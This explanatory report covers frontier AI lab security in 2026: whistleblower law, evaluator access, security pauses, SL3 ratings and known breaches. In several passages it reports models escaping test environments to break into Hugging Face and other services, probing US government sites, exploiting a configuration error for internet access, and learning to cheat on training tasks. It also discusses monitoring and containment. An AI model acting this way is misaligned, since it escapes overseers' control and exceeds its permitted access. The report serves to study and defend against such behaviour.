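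OpenAI's terms are stricter about what employees say. Apollo Research, one of its four assessors, has a team of six working inside the company for four months. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers switched off a monitoring system to meet a deadline. If OpenAI won't confirm this and the logs are missing, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the allegation. The rule keeps rumours out of a public report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence only its employees can provide. METR has proposed that labs let evaluators interview staff in private, which would protect an employee from her managers but leave OpenAI with that control.

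When a lab gives evaluators more access, thieves have another target. In March 2026, attackers stole a digital key that METR used to run public AI models. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security (METR, 2026). METR also says that its researchers can see records only from models they have permission to study, and that most of its services accept logins only from approved devices (METR, 2026). A lab has good reason to demand such precautions, and it shouldn't trust its most valuable secrets to an evaluator that can't afford them.

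Evaluators such as METR and Apollo mostly study whether models behave dangerously and whether the lab would notice, so an engineer worried that a spy could copy the weights may need to report the concern elsewhere, such as to an outside security auditor or a government agency.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A lab can't punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop her from reporting it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These protections apply to reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous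 internal reporting channel, tell the employee each month what they are doing about her report, and brief their directors every quarter.

The protection has large gaps for security warnings. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of the most serious safety incidents. A security engineer who guards the weights probably qualifies, but a product engineer who happens to find an open server may not. Violations are also easier to report if the lab's framework is precise. If the framework requires two people to approve access to unreleased weights, and one person can do it alone, the engineer can report a violation. If it requires only "appropriate" security, she may have to argue that the weakness could lead to a catastrophe.

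SB 53 might not have helped the people in OpenAI's best-known disputes. Aschenbrenner warned about the theft of secrets, which isn't clearly a catastrophic risk under the law, and he might not have counted as a covered employee. The three researchers fired in 2026 had been talking to METR and Redwood, which are neither government authorities nor part of the company.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, deals with security more directly. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report a security lapse that could let a foreign government or anyone else steal advanced AI technology. They wouldn't have to show that the lapse was illegal or could cause a catastrophe. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later sue for her job back and twice her lost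 pay.

| Who receives the warning | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| A manager or internal investigator | Protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation | Would protect reports of security lapses |
| A government authority | Same | Same |
| An outside evaluator | Not a listed recipient | Not a listed recipient |
| A journalist | Not a listed recipient | Not a listed recipient |

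It makes sense not to protect disclosures of detailed security flaws to journalists, because publishing the flaws could help thieves. The case for excluding evaluators is weaker when the lab has given them access similar to that of staff. Lawmakers could protect any evaluator that a lab has formally admitted, with the same limits on what it may publish.

Even strong legal protection works slowly. An engineer who wins her job back after two years in court has still lost two years of work in a fast-moving field, and her colleagues will have seen what happened to her. She also has to prove her case, which is easier if the company must give its reasons for dismissing her in writing.

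### Is OpenAI worse than other labs?

OpenAI has the worst public record of the leading labs on this subject, but its record has also been examined by far the most closely. Kokotajlo told the Times that the Hugging Face incident was "in some sense" a problem specific to OpenAI, because its security was so poor, but added that other AI companies weren't much better. In July 2025, however, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven it assessed to have published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI published the policy after the scandal over its exit agreements.

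Some former Anthropic employees had also signed agreements not to criticize the company, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024. He said the company wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* later that year, Anthropic promised not to use such clauses to discourage safety warnings and gave staff an anonymous way to report violations of the policy. Its use of these agreements was milder than OpenAI's, since Anthropic isn't known to have threatened to take away shares that anyone had already earned.

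No public case like Aschenbrenner's has emerged at Anthropic, but some of its researchers have given public warnings when they left. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned in February 2026 with a two-page letter saying that the world was "in peril", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Jacob Coxon resigned publicly that September. Their departures show that people can criticise the industry after leaving Anthropic, but they don't show how its managers respond when an engineer reports a weak defence. The company's defences do have weaknesses. In late October, the start-up Cathedral Systems said that it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of its models. Anthropic said that the data included business contacts and basic account records.

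The best-known complaint at Meta concerns WhatsApp, its messaging service, rather than AI. Attaullah Baig, a former security manager there, claimed in a 2025 lawsuit that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and that Meta retaliated after he warned its leaders. Meta said that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims were distorted. The public knows even less about how Google DeepMind and xAI treat security warnings. The lack of public complaints could mean that a lab fixes problems quickly or that it frightens its staff into silence.

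## When have labs slowed training or product work for security?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some of their work to improve security. Doing so is better evidence of a company's priorities than publishing a policy, because the company gives something up. But a lab can also announce a pause that costs it little or that it could hardly have avoided. A slowdown is good evidence that a lab puts security first if it meets four tests:

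- It cost the lab something it wanted, such as time in the race with its rivals.
- It came before an incident, not after one.
- A rule or the security team decided it, not an executive who was free to decide otherwise.
- It lasted.

A lab that postpones a training run because it is waiting for chips loses nothing by calling the delay a security measure. Almost any company cares about security for a while after a break-in. An executive who pauses work for security once can decide against it when a rival is closer. And if engineers return to their old jobs after a month of security work, there may be nobody to maintain their repairs.

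The tests measure how much a lab cares about security now, not how secure it is. A lab may have to stop other work to fix its systems because it neglected them earlier, and may never need such an emergency effort if it has kept up good defences for years.

The purpose of a pause also matters. In the summer of 2026, labs began to worry about containment, which means keeping their own models inside the closed systems where they train and test them. A lab that contains its models very well can still lose their weights to a bribed engineer.

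### Anthropic's effort in April 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team took charge of a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the effort took precedence over other work, including research, where necessary. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Its staff were also using AI agents on a scale that its older access controls and monitoring weren't built for, and it was adding new infrastructure quickly.

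Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved to safeguards and security from pretraining, in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data, and from reinforcement learning, in which it later learns by trial and error. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

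Anthropic lists these results:

- fewer people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold model weights or customers' data
- computing clusters that block all outbound traffic by default
- internal services that check each other's identity before they communicate
- the removal of outdated infrastructure set-ups and shared internal services
- tighter isolation of the environments in which its programs run
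- better records of what happens on its machines, so that staff can see unexpected behaviour at once

The first two protect the weights most directly, and neither is new. RAND asked labs in May 2024 to cut the number of people with access to weights, and Anthropic's October 2024 plan was for nobody to have permanent, powerful access to them. If Anthropic still had permanent accounts to remove in 2026, either it hadn't finished carrying out that plan or new permissions had accumulated since.

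The security team had a larger role in this slowdown than in any other in 2026. The team used something close to a right to demand staff from other teams, including researchers. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone resisted. Because the chief executive also wanted the effort, it doesn't show that the security team could have directed it against his wishes.

The effort clearly set Anthropic back, because stopping work on most new features gave its competitors time to catch up. It is hard to say how far, because the company's revenue kept growing fast.

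Anthropic's effort also came well before July, when labs began to disclose that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. However, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic, notes an earlier incident in April, when an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day the company announced it. Anthropic calls its effort proactive and attributes it to the growing use of AI agents, so it may not have been a response to that incident.

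Exit criteria are better than a fixed end date because a team stays until it has finished the work. But the criteria covered only the weaknesses Anthropic had thought of. On July 30, it reported three incidents in which its models had gained access to real computer systems during tests, because an outside organisation's test environment was mistakenly open to the internet. Anthropic acknowledged that its spring effort had missed such tests. It had monitored some risky tests as they happened, but had mostly reviewed a sample of the records afterwards.

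Nearly everything known about the April effort comes from Anthropic, which described it in detail on August 31, a month after disclosing those incidents. The disclosure gave the company a good reason to publicize its earlier diligence. But its claims are specific, and hundreds of employees would know if the claim that 150 engineers changed jobs were false.

### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pauses

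In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune reported that they also broke into four other services, which OpenAI hasn't named. OpenAI didn't catch the intrusion when it happened, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon allowed some of this work again under tighter limits, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

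At OpenAI, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to its security infrastructure in August, according to one person cited in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express.

The total cost is hard to estimate. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is trivial for a frontier lab. The new monitoring costs more. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If the number of chips is fixed, about one in six of those assigned to a monitored job is used for monitoring rather than for running the model. Unlike a two-week pause, the monitoring is an ongoing expense.

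OpenAI's announcement gave the Hugging Face incident as one of two reasons for slowing down, which makes it hard to fully accept the company's statement to reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident. The other reason is more to OpenAI's credit, because it restricted work on Astra, which played no part in the incident, before the model had done any known harm. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking abilities.

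OpenAI slowed work in August partly because its safety framework called for a halt at that level of danger. Mia Glaese, who runs safety and research, also described the new security requirements as a firm condition. However long it took to meet them, she said, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads," according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. But OpenAI wrote the requirements during the same weeks, so it could decide how much work they would stop.

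No rule seems to have required the transfer of engineers. Sottiaux could order it quickly because he already oversaw product development, but that also lets him call the engineers back when a product falls behind. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the labs' pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

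OpenAI was also cutting back on some risk work at about the same time. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, the company described the break-up of its Preparedness team as part of a "streamlining process" before a planned share sale. Altman had asked staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. Other staff took over the team's duties, but the break-up makes it harder to see the events of August as a general shift from products to protection.

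The slowdown was labeled as two weeks long but lasted longer. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It announced the pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as problems emerged.

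During this second pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before it resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, so it must have begun several days before the public heard of it. Since then, OpenAI has trained its frontier models without live internet access.

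In November, OpenAI said it had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. The same month, it announced its "next internal security sprint" and more than quadrupled its rewards for reports of critical flaws, with up to $172,000 for exceptional ones, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*. OpenAI had paid Hacktron's researchers $6,500 for a break-in that reached its code. Its partner in the sprint is Cathedral Systems, the start-up that said it had broken into Anthropic.

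Reuters pointed out that OpenAI announced the sprint after the news agency asked about employees' security complaints. Both training pauses also followed incidents. OpenAI has sustained its response for four months, but it has mostly responded to events that were already public or soon would be.

### Anthropic's delay to January 2027

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had raised the standards it wanted to meet before starting, both for protecting the weights and for alignment (making the model behave as intended). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, safeguards, monitoring and alignment, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders.

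Anthropic has also built highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. These clusters should make theft harder for years because they change where the work happens. A temporary team, by comparison, may only fix the problems it finds. The clusters will probably also slow researchers who are used to more convenient systems.

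Amodei said Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many an attacker could have exploited. Anthropic's systems apparently still had many flaws after the spring effort, though Amodei said the number was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry.

Delaying pretraining protects against theft much better than delaying a release, because there are no weights to steal until training begins. If Anthropic's new clusters are ready in January, the next model's weights will be behind better defences from the start. If the company had trained the model first and improved security before the launch, its most valuable files would have been on the weaker systems until the upgrade.

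Leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei pointed out. A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead. Anthropic was also improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the year before, according to a METR estimate reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a six-week delay in 2026 loses about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025.

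The loss is probably smaller than this, because Anthropic didn't stop all its work. It can improve its existing models through later stages of training, and use the chips it had set aside for pretraining to serve customers or run experiments. If another part of the project was going to be late anyway, the delay might have caused no loss at all.

Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. If so, the delay was better timed than either of OpenAI's pauses. Some doubt remains because Cathedral announced its break-in in late October, at about the time Anthropic first told investors about the delay. Anthropic had also seen both its own models and OpenAI's cause serious incidents that summer, so it had plenty of warning before it acted, although there had been no known theft of its weights.

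No outside rule required Anthropic to wait. Amodei called the company's recent steps "voluntary and unilateral", and in February Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. This condition resembles the exit criteria from the spring, except that the company as a whole has to meet it, and the people who judge whether it has done so also want the new model. The delay is ongoing, so it is too early to say whether Anthropic will keep to the condition.

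### How much of this was about theft?

The labs' announcements mix measures to stop thieves with measures to contain the labs' own models. Some measures do both, because a thief and an escaping model both need a way to send data out, but others mainly serve one purpose.

| Measure | Against theft | For containment |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer permanent accounts with access to weights (Anthropic) | Strong | Some, since a model might misuse an account |
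| Blocking or isolating clusters from the internet (both labs) | Strong for weights, weak for know-how | Strong |
| Restricted clusters for the most sensitive models (Anthropic) | Strong | Probably some |
| Tighter isolation of code that models write (OpenAI) | Some, by limiting how far an intruder can move | Strong |
| Monitoring models' reasoning and actions (OpenAI) | Weak, unless a thief works through a model | Strong |

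Isolation does little to stop an engineer from taking a file she has permission to open.

Several of Anthropic's slowdowns had almost nothing to do with theft. In February 2026, it discarded three days of Mythos training because the model was learning to cheat on its tasks. In April, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month for similar reasons, while the separate security effort was under way. After the July incidents, it paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks and some hacking tests for a shorter time. Anthropic said its internal security had not contributed to those incidents. Counting all these pauses as security work would overstate the company's concern about spies.

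OpenAI's training pauses were also mainly about containment, though some of the work they allowed time for, such as removing unnecessary permissions and recording more activity, also makes theft harder. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, separately described its defences against outside attackers: AI models check code for flaws, sort nearly all initial security alerts before a person sees them, and constantly search for routes an attacker could take. These sensible measures add protection without slowing anyone down, so they aren't evidence of what OpenAI would sacrifice for security. The transfer of a quarter of its production engineers is better evidence, but the claim comes from one anonymous source.

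OpenAI stopped some training immediately when its models broke into another company. It had made no comparable pause during the years when employees warned that outsiders could obtain its technology. The danger from its models may simply have been more urgent, but we would also expect this difference if executives react to the harm they can see. The break-in had a named victim, and officials, including some at the White House, asked questions about it, while a spy who copied OpenAI's secrets might have left nobody to complain.

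The strongest evidence that a lab slowed down to prevent theft comes from Anthropic, in April and November. According to Tech Trenches, the company said in its October 26 filing for a share sale that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to better protect its weights from theft. Five weeks later, Amodei cited both security and alignment as reasons, so it isn't clear how much of the delay was due to each.

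### Were the pauses publicity?

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after a sale that raised $81 billion, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. Tech Trenches calls it "a pause you cannot see", because nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day pretraining begins. It points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay as a business risk, then presented it to the public as leadership on safety.

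The filing is one of the best reasons to believe that the delay is real. A company can face legal trouble for misleading investors in such a document, which is why Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic also warned in the filing that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and reduce its revenue, which a company wouldn't normally tell potential shareholders as part of a publicity stunt. Anthropic could also ask METR, an outside group whose staff inside the company have wide access to its records, to confirm the planned and actual start dates.

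WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors thought the delay cost nothing. They had been able to read about the delay for a month, so the price probably reflected it already. An index provider was also adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares regardless of the delay.

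A more serious objection is that Anthropic kept selling new products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei first called on the industry to slow down, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. The delay postponed future revenue but did not hold back the products that customers could buy before the share sale. Anthropic has since put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That hold costs Anthropic more directly, but it is meant to prevent misuse by customers rather than theft.

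The same is true of what may have been Anthropic's largest sacrifice in 2026. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for the public. It was willing to wait four months over misuse and six weeks partly over theft, but the comparison doesn't suggest that theft worries it most.

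Publicity is also part of Amodei's stated strategy. He wants responsible practices to attract staff and customers so that other labs adopt the same practices, and he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join. Attracting good recruits doesn't make a security measure any less effective at protecting Anthropic's weights. But if the company maintains the measure partly for that benefit, it may lose interest once rivals have copied it or the public has stopped paying attention.

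Anthropic didn't always publicise its pauses, though. On August 19, the day after OpenAI announced its own pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks after the July incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. That pause had probably begun by the time Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails were enough. This counts against the idea that Anthropic pauses for publicity, but it also means that the company's public statements don't fully reflect what it is doing.

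OpenAI was also reportedly preparing a share sale when it paused in August. A company selling shares normally wants to show investors fast progress, so the pause could have hurt it. But after Hugging Face, investors and officials also wanted to know that OpenAI could control its models, and a visible pause helped reassure them. Nolan describes the two labs as competing to look the most careful without slowing so much that customers leave.

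Mowshowitz partly accepts Amodei's claim that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. He writes that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to by circumstances. That fits the record of 2026 better than the view that its sacrifices are pure publicity or the view that it always puts security first.

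### What have Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI done?

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to have announced anything comparable. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the American government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if needed, but the letter itself didn't delay any model. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was postponing its next training run.

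This doesn't prove that Google cares less about theft. Google is a much older company with large security teams, and it had already rebuilt its identity system when Microsoft was still replacing some signing keys by hand. Google may not have needed an emergency effort, or may have made one without announcing it. A large company can also move a few hundred engineers to security work without stopping any product, which would improve security but wouldn't count as slowing product work for it.

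There is even less evidence for Meta and xAI. Neither has described stopping a training run, delaying a release or reassigning a group of engineers to protect its models from theft. A lab that never slows down may have excellent defences or may not be looking for weaknesses, and outsiders cannot tell which without knowing how its defences perform under attack.

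## How secure are the leading labs now, and how far is that from what they need?

The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026 that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the RAND security level that should stop a criminal gang or a resentful employee but not an intelligence agency. This report is the best public evidence of how well the two labs would withstand a serious attack. According to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah, the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report.

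### The December 2026 ratings

The assessments aren't public, so outsiders don't know who carried them out, when or how, or whether the labs commissioned them. An assessor can compare a lab's defences with RAND's list of SL3 measures, or hire skilled attackers and see how far they get. The two methods may give different results. A lab that lacks one listed measure falls short of SL3 by the first method, even if a gang would find it very hard to rob. A lab may also have every measure but have set some of them up badly.

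Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to The Free Press Journal (2026). She considered this well below what it takes to stop a state like China. To improve, she said, they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give staff less access to sensitive information. Not every specialist shares her view of the danger from states, since some of the experts RAND consulted in 2024 thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone.

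Anthropic replied that protecting the most advanced models from states is a national security problem that needs more investment and cooperation between government and industry. A spokesperson also mentioned the delay to its next model's training and strict new limits on the computers used for development, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, Proto Thema reported. Neither company disputed the rating in these replies. Anthropic at least named something it had given up, while OpenAI's description was too general to show whether its security was closer to SL2 or SL4.

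According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its defences were not enough against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. Anthropic will soon sell shares and has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses, so the admission about its own defences is believable. Its claim about other developers is less believable, because it can't inspect its rivals' systems and the claim makes its own shortfall look normal.

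The admission about insiders may also help explain the "just below" rating. Since May 2025, Anthropic's security standard, ASL-3, has not covered attacks by sophisticated insiders or anyone a state has compromised. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminals. Anthropic could therefore fully meet its own standard and still fall short of RAND's.

Lisa Thiergart (2025) made an earlier estimate in *Security*, a talk she gave as co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. She thought most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few might have started on SL4, while others seemed much further behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that labs don't publish such information.

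If both Thiergart and the Financial Times' sources are right, OpenAI and Anthropic may have gained less than one level in a year and a half, even though both moved many engineers to security in that time. This is possibly because attackers have improved too. RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop, and a criminal gang with the AI tools of 2026 is more dangerous than the same gang was in 2024. A lab could therefore strengthen its defences considerably and still get the same rating.

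A theft may also do more harm now than before. On December 2, the US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though it and other American agencies added that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Foreign intelligence services may already be storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. If they stole a model that can break the encryption, they might read diplomatic or military messages that have nothing to do with the lab. They might not need the model if they could steal a written account of the mathematical discovery, which could fit in a few pages. RAND's scale for weights doesn't measure how well a lab protects such documents.

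### Four known breaches

Four recent cases give some idea of what people have managed to reach inside the leading labs.

| Case | What they reached | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google, 2022–2023 | More than 500 confidential files, including details of AI data centres | Google, at least a year after he started |
| Hacktron, OpenAI, July 2026 | Several employees' ChatGPT accounts and some internal systems, including the main code repository | Hacktron told OpenAI |
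| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI, September 2026 (alleged) | Dozens of recorded meetings | OpenAI found a recorder after about two days |
| Cathedral Systems, Anthropic, October 2026 | Sales, personnel and IT systems, with some Slack messages and meeting transcripts | Anthropic noticed part of it, and Cathedral reported it |

Only the Google case has ended in a conviction. Ding was a software engineer who worked on the company's supercomputing data centres. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of taking thousands of pages of Google's AI secrets for China, NDTV reported. When prosecutors first charged him in 2024, they said he had secretly worked for two Chinese start-ups, one of which he had founded, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*.

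According to the indictment, Ding began taking files in 2022, and Google first heard about some of them in December 2023. He told the company's investigator that he had no plans to leave, then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google learned only afterwards that he had pitched his own company to investors at a conference in China. Thiergart described Google as a company that most people see as a leader in security, yet it took more than a year to notice that an employee was copying files.

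Federal agents arrested Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national, on October 9, 2026, after the company found a hidden audio recorder in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI traced the recorder to him, went to the FBI and dismissed him, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. He has pleaded not guilty to charges of intercepting oral communications, which carry up to five years in prison. His trial is due to start on January 20, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

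The case is now a weaker example of espionage. The FBI's director said in October that the device was meant to capture discussions of OpenAI's "superintelligence" technology. But in November, prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. Judge Alex Tse then released him on a $1 million bond, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove unfounded.

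Prosecutors also said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them of meetings at OpenAI, and trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer would normally have some confidential material, so its presence doesn't prove theft. The dates of the recordings would reveal more about OpenAI's security. The company found the recorder quickly, within two days, but the dates could show that it had missed months of earlier recording. OpenAI said it saw no sign of improper access to its weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. Recordings of executive meetings can still contain valuable information.

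The other two intruders were security companies that wanted to expose weaknesses. In its reply to Reuters about Hacktron, OpenAI didn't say whether it had noticed the break-in before being told about it. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of Cathedral's activity before the start-up reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's human researchers tried for a few days and failed, and then its AI agents got in within 12 hours.

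Cathedral did not reach Anthropic's source code or weights, so its break-in is poor evidence about the SL3 rating, which concerns weights. The break-in is more useful as evidence about algorithmic secrets, because Cathedral said employees discussed sensitive details of models in the Slack channels it entered. The lab accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, by not disclosing everything it had done. If that is true, Anthropic has to rely on its own records to know what the intruders saw.

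An unnamed Trump administration official said that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. But Cathedral's founders include a former chief data officer of the Pentagon, and the company works on cyber operations for the American military. China's intelligence services have far more people and money than any start-up, but they would probably target the weights or the training methods, which may be much better protected than salary data.

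### Paying people to break in

On November 2, OpenAI announced that researchers from the start-up Cathedral would work alongside its own teams, using OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses. This is a sensible use of people who have just broken into a similar company. It gives OpenAI some control over what they touch and report, and OpenAI doesn't have to wait for an intruder to come forward.

OpenAI also raised its bug bounties. It now pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw, or up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Hacktron's three researchers had received $6,500, or about $2,200 each. At the new base rate they could have received $10,000 each, which is more likely to match what a skilled person could earn from a client in the same time.

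Higher bounties can help OpenAI learn about security flaws, even though a foreign intelligence service could easily outbid it for a way to reach the weights of a leading model. Many people who find flaws would never sell one to a spy, so OpenAI only has to pay them enough to justify the time they spend looking. Higher bounties protect much less against insiders, because an engineer who is thinking of selling a training method already has access to it and doesn't need a flaw.

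### Why a count of breaches is misleading

We can't conclude from the table that OpenAI, with two cases, is less secure than Google or Anthropic, with one each, because the public hears about a breach only if someone notices it and someone discloses it. Suppose one lab suffers ten intrusions, notices eight and announces four, while another suffers twenty, notices four and announces one. The first lab would have four times as many known breaches, although the second had twice as many intrusions and missed most of them.

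Some kinds of attackers are more likely to appear among the cases above because of how those cases became public. The Ding and Alfozan cases led to prosecutions, while Hacktron and Cathedral described their own break-ins. A spy who leaves no trace and wants no publicity would not appear. A lab can also notice an intrusion and keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year after the 2023 break-in to its internal forum.

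The same goes for thefts of model weights. Suppose states had already stolen weights twice, and each theft had a 20 percent chance of becoming public. There would still be a 64 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8) that neither had become public.

The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked better sharing of information about incidents second in importance among ways to improve AI security, and better methods for auditing AI companies seventh. The agenda's lead author and two other authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI labs and would benefit from more demand for them. The authors disclosed this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The recommendation to improve auditing is also reasonable on its merits, because an auditor can find a weakness before anyone exploits it, while a count of breaches only includes weaknesses that someone has already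 exploited.

A lab could make its security record much more informative without helping thieves. For each intrusion, it could publish how long the intruder had access, whether its own staff noticed first, and whether the intruder reached model weights or training methods. By those measures, Anthropic's response to Cathedral looks better than Google's to Ding, but the comparison is imperfect because Cathedral had no reason to hide for a year.

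### How far is SL5?

How far a lab has to go depends on which attackers it needs to stop. Anthropic's own policy recommends roughly SL4 for any developer whose models could automate AI research or replace scarce experts in making new biological weapons. A lab at SL3 with such a model is one level short of that, and two levels short of what it needs if a top state makes the lab one of its main targets.

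Thiergart argued that labs should prepare for SL5 even if Chinese developers catch up and have less reason to steal, because sabotage would then become more attractive. If two countries are level when AI starts to do most AI research, progress could become so fast that a lab might never catch up after an attacker secretly damaged its training run. This depends on how fast such research would go, which she admitted nobody knows. By her reasoning, labs need to protect weights against tampering as well as copying, even if similar models are free to download.

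The SL5 Standard, published in 2026, breaks the goal into 43 specific protections, called controls, and groups them by subject into ten families. Its target is 2028 or 2029. That is close to the timeline Thiergart described in May 2025, when her task force wanted American labs to have the option of SL5 within three years. A lab with that option would have the buildings, equipment and vetted staff ready, and could switch to the strictest rules when a model became valuable or dangerous enough.

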